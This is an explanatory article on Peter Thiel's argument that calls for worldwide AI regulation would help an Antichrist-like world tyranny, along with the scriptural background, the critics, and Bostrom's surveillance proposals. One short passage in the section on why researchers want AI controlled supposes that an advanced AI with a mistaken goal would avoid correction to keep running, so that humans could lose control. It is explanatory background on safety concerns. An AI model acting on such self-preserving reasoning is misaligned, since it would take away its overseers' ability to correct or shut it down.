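# The claim that global AI safety regulation would bring the Antichrist to power

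## The biblical Antichrist and the calls to control AI

Peter Thiel, a German-American technology investor, has argued since 2023 that the Antichrist will come to power by promising to protect people from catastrophe. In Christian teaching the Antichrist is the deceiver who opposes Christ before the end of history, and many traditions expect him to rule the whole world. Thiel says that such a ruler would invoke runaway artificial intelligence (AI), among other catastrophes, and that people who call for worldwide limits on AI are preparing a one-world tyranny.

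The argument is political theology, which uses religious ideas to explain or justify political authority. AI researchers and the Catholic Church have opposed it, and it has divided religious conservatives in the United States. It combines the language of the New Testament with that of computer science, and few people know both well.

### The biblical passages

The word "Antichrist" appears in only three passages of the Bible, all in the first and second letters of John, according to CenSAMM's *Antichrist* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements. The Greek prefix *anti* can mean "against" or "in place of", so the word can describe both an enemy of Christ and a counterfeit Christ.

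The letters date from around the end of the first century, and the first was written for a congregation that had split. In *1 John*, as published with notes by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the writer reminds his readers that they had heard "the antichrist was coming" and tells them that "many antichrists have appeared". He means the people who have left the congregation, and he defines an antichrist as anyone who denies that Jesus is the Christ. In USCCB's *2 John* the label goes to deceivers who do not accept that Jesus Christ came in the flesh. Word on Fire's *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley?* (2026), a Catholic essay, contrasts this with modern doubts. The first readers seem to have had little trouble with a divine Jesus, but many people of the time found it preposterous that he had a body. A later chapter of 1 John adds a "spirit of the antichrist" that is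 already in the world. Neither letter describes the antichrist as a ruler.

The second letter to the Thessalonians describes a figure closer to a ruler. The letter bears Paul's name, but scholars dispute whether he wrote it. It was written to calm a congregation that had heard that the day of the Lord, Christ's return in judgment, was at hand. According to the letter, many people must first fall away from the faith, and a "lawless one" must appear, who will seat himself in God's temple, claim to be a god and deceive people with false wonders. Christ will then kill him with the breath of his mouth.

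For the time being, Paul adds, something is holding the lawless one back. The Greek word is *katechon*, "restrainer". He uses it first in the neuter, as if for a force, and then in the masculine, as if for a person. His readers evidently knew what he meant, and nobody since has been sure. The annotators of the USCCB translation give the traditional answer as the Roman empire and its emperor, the bulwarks that held back chaos. They also list rivals:

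- an angelic power, perhaps the archangel Michael;
- the preaching of the gospel, which must reach all nations before the end can come, with Paul himself as the one who restrains;
- a quite different translation, "the seizing power", which would refer to an outbreak of ecstatic prophecy in the congregation itself.

Philip Almond, a historian of religion, suggests in *The Origins of the Antichrist Tradition* that Paul probably left the matter vague on purpose, to gain time with an anxious audience.

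The phrase "peace and safety" comes from Paul's first letter to the same congregation. He warns that the day of the Lord will come like a thief at night, just when people are telling each other that all is well. USCCB's *1 Thessalonians* translates their words as "Peace and security", and the World English Bible's *First Letter to the Thessalonians* has "Peace and safety". Paul does not identify the speakers, and the lawless one does not appear in the chapter. Paul advises the congregation to stay alert and sober. Thiel, however, called the phrase the slogan of the Antichrist in a 2024 interview, according to *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, an article on the Christian website Seen & Unseen.

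In Matthew 24, Jesus foretells the destruction of the Jerusalem temple, and his disciples ask when it will happen and what sign will mark the end of the age. He tells them they will hear of "wars and rumours of wars", the familiar wording among the translations in Bible Gateway's *Matthew 24:6*. In USCCB's *Matthew*, he then tells them not to be alarmed, because "it will not yet be the end". He warns of false messiahs whose wonders might deceive even the faithful, and of a "desolating abomination" in the temple, an expression that goes back to the Syrian king Antiochus IV, who put up a statue of Zeus there in 167 BC. He says that only God the Father knows when the end will come.

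In USCCB's *Revelation*, chapter 13 describes a beast with world power. It rises out of the sea and receives authority over "every tribe, people, tongue, and nation" for forty-two months. A second beast rises from the earth to serve it. The second beast works wonders, has people make an image of the first, and gives the image breath so that it can speak. It also forces everyone, rich and poor, to take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody without the mark may buy or sell. The mark is the first beast's name or its number, 666. The bishops' annotators read the sea beast as the Roman empire and think the number most likely stands for the emperor Nero, because the numerical values of the letters in the Greek form of his name, written in Hebrew script, add up to 666.

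### How later readers made one figure

Later readers took centuries to identify these authors' villains with one another, which none of the authors does himself. Almond traces the steps in *The Origins of the Antichrist Tradition*. Around the middle of the second century Polycarp, the bishop of Smyrna, still used "antichrist" only for the heretics of his own day. About thirty years later Irenaeus, the bishop of Lyons, used it for an individual who would arise at the end of history, and described him by combining several older traditions about such figures. Much of the character came from the book of Daniel, written in the 160s BC, whose author presented Antiochus IV as a final tyrant who deceives, blasphemes and persecutes for three and a half years until God destroys him.

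A full life story came only around 950, after Gerberga, the wife of the French king, asked a monk named Adso about the Antichrist's origin and power. Almond, in *The Antichrist*, calls Adso's reply the first biography of the figure. Adso's Antichrist bribes people with gold and silver, terrorises or dazzles those he can't bribe, and has those who still hold out tortured to death. In Almond's view, Christians needed such a figure because they believed that Christ had overcome evil, yet evil continued, and they expected him to return soon, yet he did not come. A last enemy whom Christ would defeat at the end of time made sense of both disappointments.

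Ideas of the Antichrist kept changing. Adso had described a tyrant outside the Church, but by about 1200, Almond writes, there was also a rival idea of a deceiver inside it, whom the followers of the Italian monk Joachim of Fiore identified with the papacy. Luther and Calvin made the charge against the pope a theme of the Reformation. Britain's ruling elite identified Napoleon as the Antichrist. Word on Fire also lists Muhammad, Luther himself, Ronald Reagan, Mikhail Gorbachev, Barack Obama and Donald Trump among those who have been given the name. From the middle of the nineteenth century, according to Almond, people increasingly used it to demonise opponents, with little or no prediction attached.

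Christians still disagree about whether the name belongs to a person at all. The Lutheran-founded website Enter the Bible's *Bible in the World* explains the word in John's letters as a type or class of people. The Catechism of the Catholic Church describes a final religious deception that offers people "an apparent solution to their problems" at the price of the truth. For American Protestants there are figures. Smietana (2016), in *Pastors*, reported a telephone survey of 1,000 senior pastors by the evangelical firm Lifeway Research:

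| What the Antichrist is | Share of pastors |
|---|---|
| A figure who will arise in the future | 49% |
| A personification of evil | 14% |
| No individual Antichrist | 12% |
| An institution | 7% |
| Someone who has already been here | 6% |

Answers varied widely by denomination, and also by education. Among Pentecostal pastors, 83% expected a future Antichrist, as did 75% of Baptists, while close to three in ten Lutherans, Methodists and Presbyterians chose the personification. Of pastors without a college degree, 68% expected a future figure, compared with 39% of those with a master's. The survey is ten years old and covers only clergy. Still, a warning that the Antichrist will one day take power would appeal most naturally to the pastors in the first row of the table, about half of those surveyed.

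### Why some researchers want AI under control

The fear behind the calls to control AI does not depend on religious belief. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a situation unlike its training. This is tolerable as long as people can catch the system's mistakes and switch it off.

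The worry is about AI systems that plan, write software and persuade better than people do. If such a system had a goal somewhat different from the one its makers intended, it would have a reason to avoid correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. People might permanently lose control, and some researchers think human extinction could follow. Others worry more about people using AI to build weapons or attack computer networks.

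The worst outcomes are usually called existential risks. These include human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a tyranny that never ended. Thiel and the people he criticises therefore both fear permanent tyranny, at least in theory.

The best-known expression of the concern is the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of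 Anthropic. An open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments had appeared shortly before.

Some commentators suspected that the company heads took part for publicity or to shape regulation in their companies' favour. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, objected to warnings about powerful AI from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Human Rights Watch and others wanted scientists to deal with known harms before speculative ones. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and called bias, misinformation and cyberattacks urgent too.

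The sentence was the idea of David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who wanted something short enough for people of differing views to sign. By March 2026 he was describing the danger as already present, in a *Fortune* article titled "Rogue AI is already here".

The sentence doesn't propose a law, a treaty or a new institution, so signing it committed nobody to a policy. But many people who share the fear want global AI governance, a loose term for rules or institutions that bind AI developers across borders, from shared standards to an enforced treaty. They want it because a country that holds back alone doesn't stop other countries from building the system it fears. Thiel attacks this international element.

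### Peter Thiel

Thiel was born in Frankfurt and moved to the United States as an infant. He studied philosophy and then law at Stanford, where he met René Girard, a French thinker whose theory of imitation and rivalry influenced him. In 1998 he co-founded the company that became PayPal, the online payments business, and he ran it until eBay bought it in 2002 for $1.5 billion. In 2003 he launched Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and businesses, and he still chairs it. He became Facebook's first outside investor in 2004, with a $500,000 stake, and a year later set up the venture capital firm Founders Fund with two former PayPal partners. *Forbes* put his fortune at $37.7 billion in October 2026. He was an early backer of Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and of J. D. Vance, who became vice-president in 2025 and whose 2022 Senate campaign Thiel helped fund.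 His views on the Antichrist are therefore those of an investor in the technology who has allies in the government that might regulate it.

They are also unusual as prophecy, because readers who search the news for signs of the Antichrist have tended to suspect technology. Revelation 13 lends itself to this reading, since it describes a talking image and a mark that people need in order to buy or sell. Popular prophecy writers in the United States have identified the mark with barcodes and, later, implanted microchips. The same habit of reading would make AI itself the suspect, and the Word on Fire essayist even asked ChatGPT whether it was the antichrist. It answered no. Thiel instead suspects the people who want to restrain AI, and he chairs a company whose software critics accuse of enabling surveillance. The puzzle is how a text about a ruler who controls all buying and selling could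 become a case against regulating the technology that might make such control possible.

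## Thiel's argument, step by step

Thiel resolves this puzzle through fear. People would not normally let a ruler control all buying and selling, he reasons, but they might if the alternative seemed to be the end of the world. In his argument, people fear dangerous technology, and the ruler offers to control it in return for that power.

Thiel gave the fullest public version of his argument in an interview with the broadcaster Peter Robinson, which the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, recorded on 8 October 2024 and released in two parts. He gave a sharper version in four private lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, which began on 15 September 2025. The ACTS 17 Collective, a non-profit whose initials stand for "Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society", organised the lectures. Smith (2025) announced the series in *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private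 sold-out lectures at a club*, and Michaelson's *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist* describes $200 tickets and a ban on phones and streaming.

Despite the ban, reporters at The Washington Post (2025) obtained leaked recordings, published their story on 10 October and played excerpts in a podcast later that month. The libertarian magazine Reason also obtained recordings, and its article *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* assigns the main quotations to particular lectures. The longest word-for-word passages are in a newsletter article, The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* Its commentary is hostile, but its author checked the transcripts against audio. Where its passages overlap with those in Reason or in AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), the wording agrees.

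His other appearances have left very uneven records:

- 2023, Paris: first major lecture, unrecorded; Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* reconstructs it from people who were there.
- 21 February 2024, Miami: recorded interview for the podcast Conversations with Tyler.
- 8 October 2024, Stanford: the Hoover Institution interview, with full transcripts.
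- By September 2025, Oxford and Harvard: off-the-record lectures, mentioned in a hostile essay, The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*
- By September 2025, University of Austin: private lectures, confirmed by a friend and colleague, Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*.
- By autumn 2025, University of Innsbruck: four lectures, known mainly through a hostile summary, The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*.
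- September and October 2025, San Francisco: the four leaked lectures.
- January 2026, Paris: a further stop on the tour, listed by Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*.
- March 2026, Rome: the lecture series again, close to the Vatican.
- September and October 2026, Nashville: four Monday evenings, covered by a critical local reporter, Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*.

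### The five steps

Thiel makes the argument through novels, old films and history, and rarely lays it out as a chain of premises. It can be set out in five steps. The steps called empirical below concern facts that evidence could settle, political steps concern how people and governments behave, and theological steps depend on reading scripture as a guide to the future.

1. People can now destroy civilisation with technology of their own making. (Empirical)
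2. Fear of that destruction makes people demand peace and safety above everything else. (Political)
3. Only a power that reaches everywhere could stop dangerous science. (Political)
4. Such a power would be totalitarian and very hard to undo. (Political)
5. The Antichrist would therefore rise by talking about Armageddon without pause. (Theological)

Armageddon is the site of the final battle in the book of Revelation, and Thiel uses the word for any catastrophe that would end civilisation.

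Thiel concedes nearly everything about the risks themselves. In the first part of the Hoover Institution interview, he lists nuclear war, engineered pathogens, AI-guided weapons and environmental damage, and says there is "some truth to all of them". He says the world seemed too big for anyone to destroy until the atomic bomb in 1945, as even the First World War did not reach much of the planet. Following his teacher René Girard, he reads the biblical apocalypse as a forecast of what people will do to one another with ever stronger weapons, not as a punishment from God. Because this reading makes the prophecy depend on human choices, he can treat it as a warning and deny that the outcome is fixed.

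His view of AI in that interview was fairly moderate. He ranked the arrival of ChatGPT with that of the internet in the late 1990s and dismissed talk of a godlike intelligence as nonsense. He took nearer-term military uses seriously. Armies want drones that act on their own, he said, because an enemy can jam the link to a human operator, and the United States and China are already in an arms race. He sided with technology against its opponents but judged that "the effective altruists are winning the argument" about AI's dangers. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it is a major funder of AI safety work.

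Thiel complained that people who worry about catastrophe are not apocalyptic enough. He said each group thinks only about its own danger, so nuclear campaigners ignore AI and climate campaigners ignore engineered viruses. He would like to put them all in a room to argue out their priorities, and he would add totalitarian world government to their list, because he considers it as big a danger as the others.

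Thiel's claim about fear began with what he calls a plot hole in two novels of the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist wins over the world with hypnotic speeches, and neither author explains why people submit. Thiel thinks they could not have explained it, because nobody yet feared weapons that could destroy the world. In the second part of the Hoover Institution interview, Robinson plays a 1946 film about atomic energy that presents viewers with a choice of "one world or none". Thiel hears the same choice in Paul's phrase "peace and safety". He has no objection to peace or safety, but he thinks people will give up far more for them now, when the promise means survival, than they would have in 1750, when it meant an end to ordinary wars.

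Thiel cites Anthony Fauci, the American official who became the face of the response to Covid-19, as an example of how fear can steer policy. He thinks the lockdowns and masks made little sense for a kind of flu but were roughly right for an escaped bioweapon, and he supposes that Fauci feared Covid was such a weapon but was too frightened to say so. Thiel presents this as a guess. The history since 1945 is better evidence, though it is mixed. Fear of nuclear war led to calls for world government, but eighty years later none exists.

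Thiel argues that only a universal power could stop dangerous science, and he relies on the views of people who want it stopped. Robinson reads him a passage in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, says that problems such as nuclear weapons and pandemics call for effective global governance. Thiel says that any gap in a ban on AI would let someone build the dangerous system, so somebody would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Robinson also raises the view of Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, that large government is acceptable if the smallest capable unit makes each decision. Thiel replies that this works badly once a danger becomes absolute, because nobody will leave nuclear weapons or the climate to the city of Palo Alto.

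This reasoning is most convincing for a technology that a few people could build with ordinary equipment. It is weaker for one that needs rare materials or very large installations, because inspectors can find those without monitoring what anyone types.

Thiel's reasons for expecting tyranny are mostly familiar. He cites Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and adds that a one-world state, his term for a single government over everyone, would leave "no outside left". Under ordinary governments, people who dislike the rules or the taxes can move, as Americans do to Texas or Florida, which partly limits what a government can demand. A world state would resemble East Germany with no West to escape to. It would also be the largest possible crowd, and he thinks the Bible is right to distrust crowds. He calls a totalitarian world government irreversible because people would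 have no rival state to compare it with and nowhere else to start again.

Thiel then links this argument to the Antichrist of the New Testament. In the interview, he calls the link a "speculative thesis" and says that if an Antichrist ever gained power, it would be through constant talk of Armageddon. Robinson paraphrases this as scaring people and then offering to save them, and Thiel agrees. Thiel had dropped the conditional by the first San Francisco lecture, where Reason quotes him as saying that the Antichrist "will come to power" in this way. He cited Matthew 24:6, the verse about wars and rumours of wars.

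He also leaves open whether the Antichrist is a type of person, such as Nero or Napoleon, a system, such as communism, or a last dictator. This makes the thesis hard to test, because an AI treaty could count as the Antichrist's work even if no dictator ever appeared.

### What remains without the theology

Thiel told Robinson that one can describe the whole matter in a "rationalist, non theological way" and take the prophecies seriously without taking them completely literally. Without the theology, some of his conclusions hold up better than others.

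| Conclusion | With the theology removed |
|---|---|
| A permanent world tyranny belongs among the existential risks | Stands |
| Fear of catastrophe could help such a tyranny to power | Stands |
| The tyranny deserves more worry than the catastrophes | Rests only on how few people worry about it |
| The tyranny will come before the final catastrophe | Falls |
| People who warn of catastrophe do the Antichrist's work | Falls |

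The conclusions that hold up are serious, and many people with no religious belief would accept them. An ambitious politician could well use a real danger to gain powers that outlast it. Someone could believe this and still want strict rules for AI, provided the rules came with courts, time limits and rivals able to say no.

Thiel says that educated people can discuss Armageddon by pointing at a newspaper, while anyone who mentions the Antichrist gets strange looks. He infers from this taboo that people underrate the danger of a world state, because they see it as the solution to all the other dangers, and that they should worry about it more than the rest. Effective altruists reason in a similar way when they look for neglected problems. But neglect alone is a poor guide to priority, since people also neglect very unlikely dangers, and Thiel admits that nobody knows how to assign probabilities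 to the dangers he discusses. He also overstates the neglect, since the usual definitions of existential risk already include permanent tyranny.

Thiel then takes the order of events from the Bible, where, as he reads it, the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon follows anyway. He imagines a world state that suppresses everyone's freedom for the sake of safety, and then "the AI still goes mad". If history must go this way, giving up freedom for safety is a mistake, because the safety never arrives. Without the prophecy, it is an open question whether international control would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and by how much.

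### The claim that science has stalled

Long before he lectured on the Antichrist, Thiel argued that technology had slowed down, and he has since made the slowdown part of the prophecy. He makes an exception for a "narrow cone" of progress around computers, the internet and perhaps AI. In other fields, he says, the flying cars, supersonic travel and cures for disease that people expected in the 1960s did not come. He prefers to measure progress by living standards, and he says that the average millennial is having a harder time than their parents did at the same age.

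He also roughly calculates that if science advances as fast as it did a century ago, and about 100 times as many people now have PhDs, each of them achieves on average 99% less than a predecessor did in 1924. The arithmetic is right, although the factor of 100 is his own estimate. The calculation shows falling output per researcher, not a halt in science, and it doesn't identify the cause. He considers several explanations: too much regulation, bad schools, and the economist Tyler Cowen's idea that earlier generations made the easy discoveries. He grants some truth to these, though he suspects that the last may be an excuse.

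Thiel has come to favour fear as the explanation for the slowdown. He thinks that after Hiroshima, people began to see science as a trap they were building for themselves, and slowed down without quite deciding to. This supports his argument because it means the demand for safety is already shaping society, decades before any Antichrist. It also lets him argue that although the technologies are dangerous, doing without them is "even more dangerous". In an economy that doesn't grow, one person can gain only at another's expense, so politics becomes nastier and, he expects, more authoritarian.

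But Thiel also grants that the slowdown may have saved everyone. He told Robinson that going slowly was perhaps better than racing towards Armageddon, and that a society with the technology of the cartoon *The Jetsons* might have destroyed itself by now. He recalls that Kennedy and Khrushchev got through the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, but doubts that it would have gone well every time.

This concession is a problem for his argument. If fear held back dangerous technology for decades while the world remained divided among rival states, then caution does not always require a universal government. Thiel could answer that the slowdown was only partial, since the nuclear powers went on to build thousands of warheads, and that a partial slowdown might not be enough for AI. That answer would preserve the third step, but only for technologies so dangerous that a partial slowdown is not enough.

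### The Luddite and the legionnaires

Thiel expects the Antichrist to be an enemy of science because of the slowdown. "In the 17th, 18th century, the Antichrist would have been a Dr. Strangelove," he said in the first San Francisco lecture, as Gizmodo quotes it, meaning a scientist like the deranged weapons expert of the 1964 film. On this view, science was bold then and people believed in it, so a deceiver would have offered them more of it. Today the deceiver would offer to stop it, so Thiel describes the Antichrist of the 21st century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

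Thiel said the Luddite was someone like "Greta or Eliezer", meaning Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the second lecture he added Bostrom and called the three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because they "argue for world government to stop science". Legionnaires serve under a commander, so Thiel is accusing them of preparing the way for someone else, perhaps without knowing it. Yudkowsky is an odd choice of enemy because, as Gizmodo points out, Thiel once funded him.

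Thiel's tone has hardened since 2024, when he thought effective altruists were winning the debate on AI. In the interview that year, he already imagined that the Antichrist would present himself as a great humanitarian, a philanthropist and an effective altruist. By the 2026 Nashville lectures, Tuddenham reports, he said the movement's ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Fortune (2026) describes the theory as escalating in stages, from the private lectures to two essays Thiel co-wrote for the religious journal *First Things*.

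Safety advocates treat evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe as a reason for binding rules, and the stronger the evidence, the stricter they think the rules should be. Thiel can accept the same evidence and become more afraid of the rules, because good evidence makes it easier to frighten people into them. He therefore sees the advocates' warnings as a sign that a different disaster is coming. Research on the dangers of AI cannot settle this disagreement, since every alarming result strengthens both sides. They would have to argue about institutions instead, including whether those who control AI could be held in check and whether anyone could remove them later.

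A warning about AI is weak evidence that a world dictator is coming. Even if a future dictator would be certain to give such a warning, honest people would almost certainly give it too if the danger is real, as Thiel concedes it is. The warning is therefore about as likely whether or not a dictator is coming, so hearing it should hardly change anyone's estimate. Thiel's own lectures show the problem, because he spends hours telling people that civilisation may end.

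A better test would look for someone who both warns of catastrophe and asks for a power over the whole world that nobody could escape or take back. Fewer honest people would ask for that, so the request would be stronger evidence than the warning alone. This is also a fairer reading of Thiel, who accuses the legionnaires of wanting world government as well as being alarmed. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk would not make anyone a suspect under this test, because its signatories asked for no new institution. But when Thiel says only that the Antichrist will talk about Armageddon "non-stop", he leaves out the demand for power, and everyone who worries aloud about AI becomes a suspect.

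### Tax treaties and the mark of the beast

If the ruler is a single human being, he must take over the entire world within one lifetime, a problem Thiel discusses as the Antichrist's "velocity". Thiel emphasizes the age of 33, at which Christ and Alexander the Great died, and concludes that the Antichrist will be a young conqueror. He also suggests that the minimum age of 35 for American presidents may be an "anti-Antichrist measure", though The Nerd Reich notes that there is no historical evidence for this.

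His more substantial answer is that the conqueror would find most of what he needs already built. In the second lecture, according to Reason, Thiel borrowed the image of Leviathan, the all-powerful state in Thomas Hobbes's book of 1651, and said that the Antichrist would ride it to take over the world. In the third he described the parts that he thinks exist. Over 25 years, "under cover of relative peace and safety", governments had constructed an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture". His examples were specific:

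- the Patriot Act, the American security law of 2001;
- the erosion of Swiss banking secrecy;
- the Common Reporting Standard, under which governments exchange information about bank accounts that people hold abroad;
- FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime;
- SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks around the world process payments.

"It's become quite difficult to hide one's money," Thiel said. AFP reports that he thinks the system leaves the wealthy with only an "illusion of power and autonomy". He ties it to the mark of the beast in Revelation 13, which he thinks would be permission from an authority that can see and block every payment. He seems to have kept the theme in lectures, recordings of which also leaked to the technology site The Verge. According to The Christian Post's *4 highlights from Peter Thiel’s leaked ‘Antichrist’ lectures* (2026), he predicts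 that the Antichrist will "abolish financial freedom".

This is the most concrete evidence Thiel has for his political steps. The agencies, laws and networks he names are real, and a government that can cut people off from payments has a power that rulers in earlier centuries lacked. But they belong to separate states or rest on agreements between them, and no single authority controls them all. Thiel himself points out that the United States stays outside the Common Reporting Standard. Governments also built these systems to collect taxes, stop terrorists and enforce sanctions, not because they feared Armageddon. Worldwide surveillance can evidently grow for ordinary reasons, which is worrying but doesn't prove that warnings about AI lead to tyranny.

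The claim is also in tension with Thiel's career. Ross Douthat, a columnist for *The New York Times*, suggested to him that Palantir's surveillance technology could be a tool for the Antichrist. Thiel partly concedes the point. He told the San Francisco audience that PayPal had been an attempt to evade the world's powers, that it "got co-opted" in some ways, and that people then had to build new things such as Bitcoin. He also said that firms like PayPal and Palantir would never be "simply in sync" with Washington.

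### America on both sides

Thiel sees the same double role in the United States. In the Hoover Institution interview, he called the country a natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the katechon, Paul's unnamed restrainer. He repeated the idea in San Francisco, calling America ground zero for both the one-world state and the resistance to it.

Thiel bases his case for America as restrainer on the Cold War. Anti-communism was the international ideology that opposed communism's plan for one world under one system. Thiel prefers this anti-communist liberalism to what he calls "lame libertarian abstractions". He praised the CIA of the 1960s through the 1980s as a rogue body outside the State Department, and said people could do "some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

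Thiel's case for America as Antichrist is that a world state would need military, financial and ideological power, and the United States has more of all three than anyone else. If things went wrong there, he says, Franklin Roosevelt's officials would in effect have got their wish to run the world. So he thinks it matters a great deal who becomes president of the United States, and hardly at all who becomes president of Europe.

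Thiel also says that a katechon, or restrainer, that works for a time will not necessarily work for all times. He counts the Austrian statesman Metternich and the good aspects of the Roman empire as katechons of their day. Americans therefore cannot use the idea to tell whether a given use of their country's power, such as leading an agreement to inspect AI laboratories, holds the Antichrist back or brings him closer.

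He is just as elusive about individuals. He considered whether Bill Gates was the Antichrist and decided he was not. He said he would listen to anyone who could argue, sincerely and rationally, that Donald Trump is. A spokesman then told The Washington Post that Thiel does not believe Trump is the Antichrist, and that the offer was a challenge Trump's critics could not meet in practice. Thiel also fears what he calls a caesaropapist state, in which one authority rules both church and government, so a Christian world empire would alarm him too.

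### No formula for resistance

Thiel declines to say what people should do. Reason reports that he refused to give a "systematic formula" for fighting the Antichrist and told his listeners to think for themselves. In the last lecture he said that the people present would have to make choices. He had given Robinson much the same answer a year earlier, saying that the first step was to think about these things really hard.

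Thiel uses biblical language partly because it changes how people see the choice. "One world or none" sounds like a complete list of options, and everyone chooses one world because nobody wants none. People look for a way between the options when the choice is "Antichrist or Armageddon", since both sound evil. Thiel believes this narrow path exists, and says the religious phrasing "sounds crazier, but it's actually more hopeful".

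Thiel rules out ending globalisation altogether, which he considers close to impossible, and trusting it to work out by itself, which he considers foolish. He also rejects the idea that Christians should withdraw into their own communities, because they would then no longer oppose the people they fear. The closest he comes to practical advice is that countries should keep signing trade treaties but send negotiators who don't believe in free trade, since he thinks only sceptics will fight over the details.

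One could apply the same advice to AI and send people who distrust world government to negotiate a limited treaty, with a narrow purpose and a way to withdraw. The five steps don't rule this out. They also don't show where the danger begins between a national law on testing AI systems and a world police force. Thiel describes regulation as a road towards the one-world state, but almost any rule is somewhere on that road, including those he would presumably want against engineered viruses.

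## What AI safety advocates propose and how they answer

Thiel accuses Thunberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky of wanting a world government to stop science. Thunberg campaigns about the climate, so on AI the accusation concerns Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and it is partly right about each. Bostrom discusses something close to world government, but as a way to let science continue safely. Yudkowsky wants to stop one branch of research, through a treaty between states rather than a world government.

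### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black ball by luck rather than care.

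He illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines that physicists had instead discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. So would threats of punishment, because a few people would destroy a city even if the police were certain to catch them. If only one person in a million were like that, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 of them.

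The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake;
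- people and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

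Bostrom considers censorship, control of materials, deterrence and more careful risk assessment, and concludes that none of them would work against every kind of black ball. The remaining options are extremely effective policing within states and effective governance among them. Homemade bombs would require policing. An arms race in which whoever strikes first wins would require global governance, since governments themselves would be the danger. A virus that could kill billions if one person released it would require both. In that case, Bostrom argues, a state that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

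He also sketches the most intense form this policing might take, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit all the time. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

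The surveillance state that Thiel attributes to Bostrom does appear in Bostrom's writing. Thiel's remark that someone would have to monitor every keystroke also has a basis there, since Bostrom points out that the operators of such a system could see everything people type. Bostrom also writes that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust, which is nearly the bargain Thiel expects the Antichrist to offer.

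But Bostrom doesn't recommend the bargain. He says the article "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, because he has left out most of the case against surveillance and global governance. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a bad enough ideology captured it, political progress might end for good, since nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. He suggests that one might start with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, closer tracking of dangerous materials and a stronger ban on biological weapons. He adds that these would cover only some of the dangers, and that deeper changes may be the only general protection.

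Thiel's summary is least accurate on science. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said that Bostrom's solution would stop dangerous technologies and "force people to not have too diverse a set of views". Bostrom argues that policing and global governance together would make it safe to continue scientific and technological development even if the urn contains a black ball. He does list diverse motives as part of the problem, but he concludes that changing them would be difficult and would give only very partial protection unless human nature were re-engineered worldwide. He also counts pressure to conform among the drawbacks of surveillance.

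The passage Robinson read to Thiel made Bostrom's article sound more specific than it is. The passage listed "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats", but Bostrom's sentence doesn't include these examples and concerns problems of international coordination in general. The change is small and doesn't reverse his meaning, but it made his description of what a hypothetical danger would require sound to viewers like a plan for dealing with present dangers.

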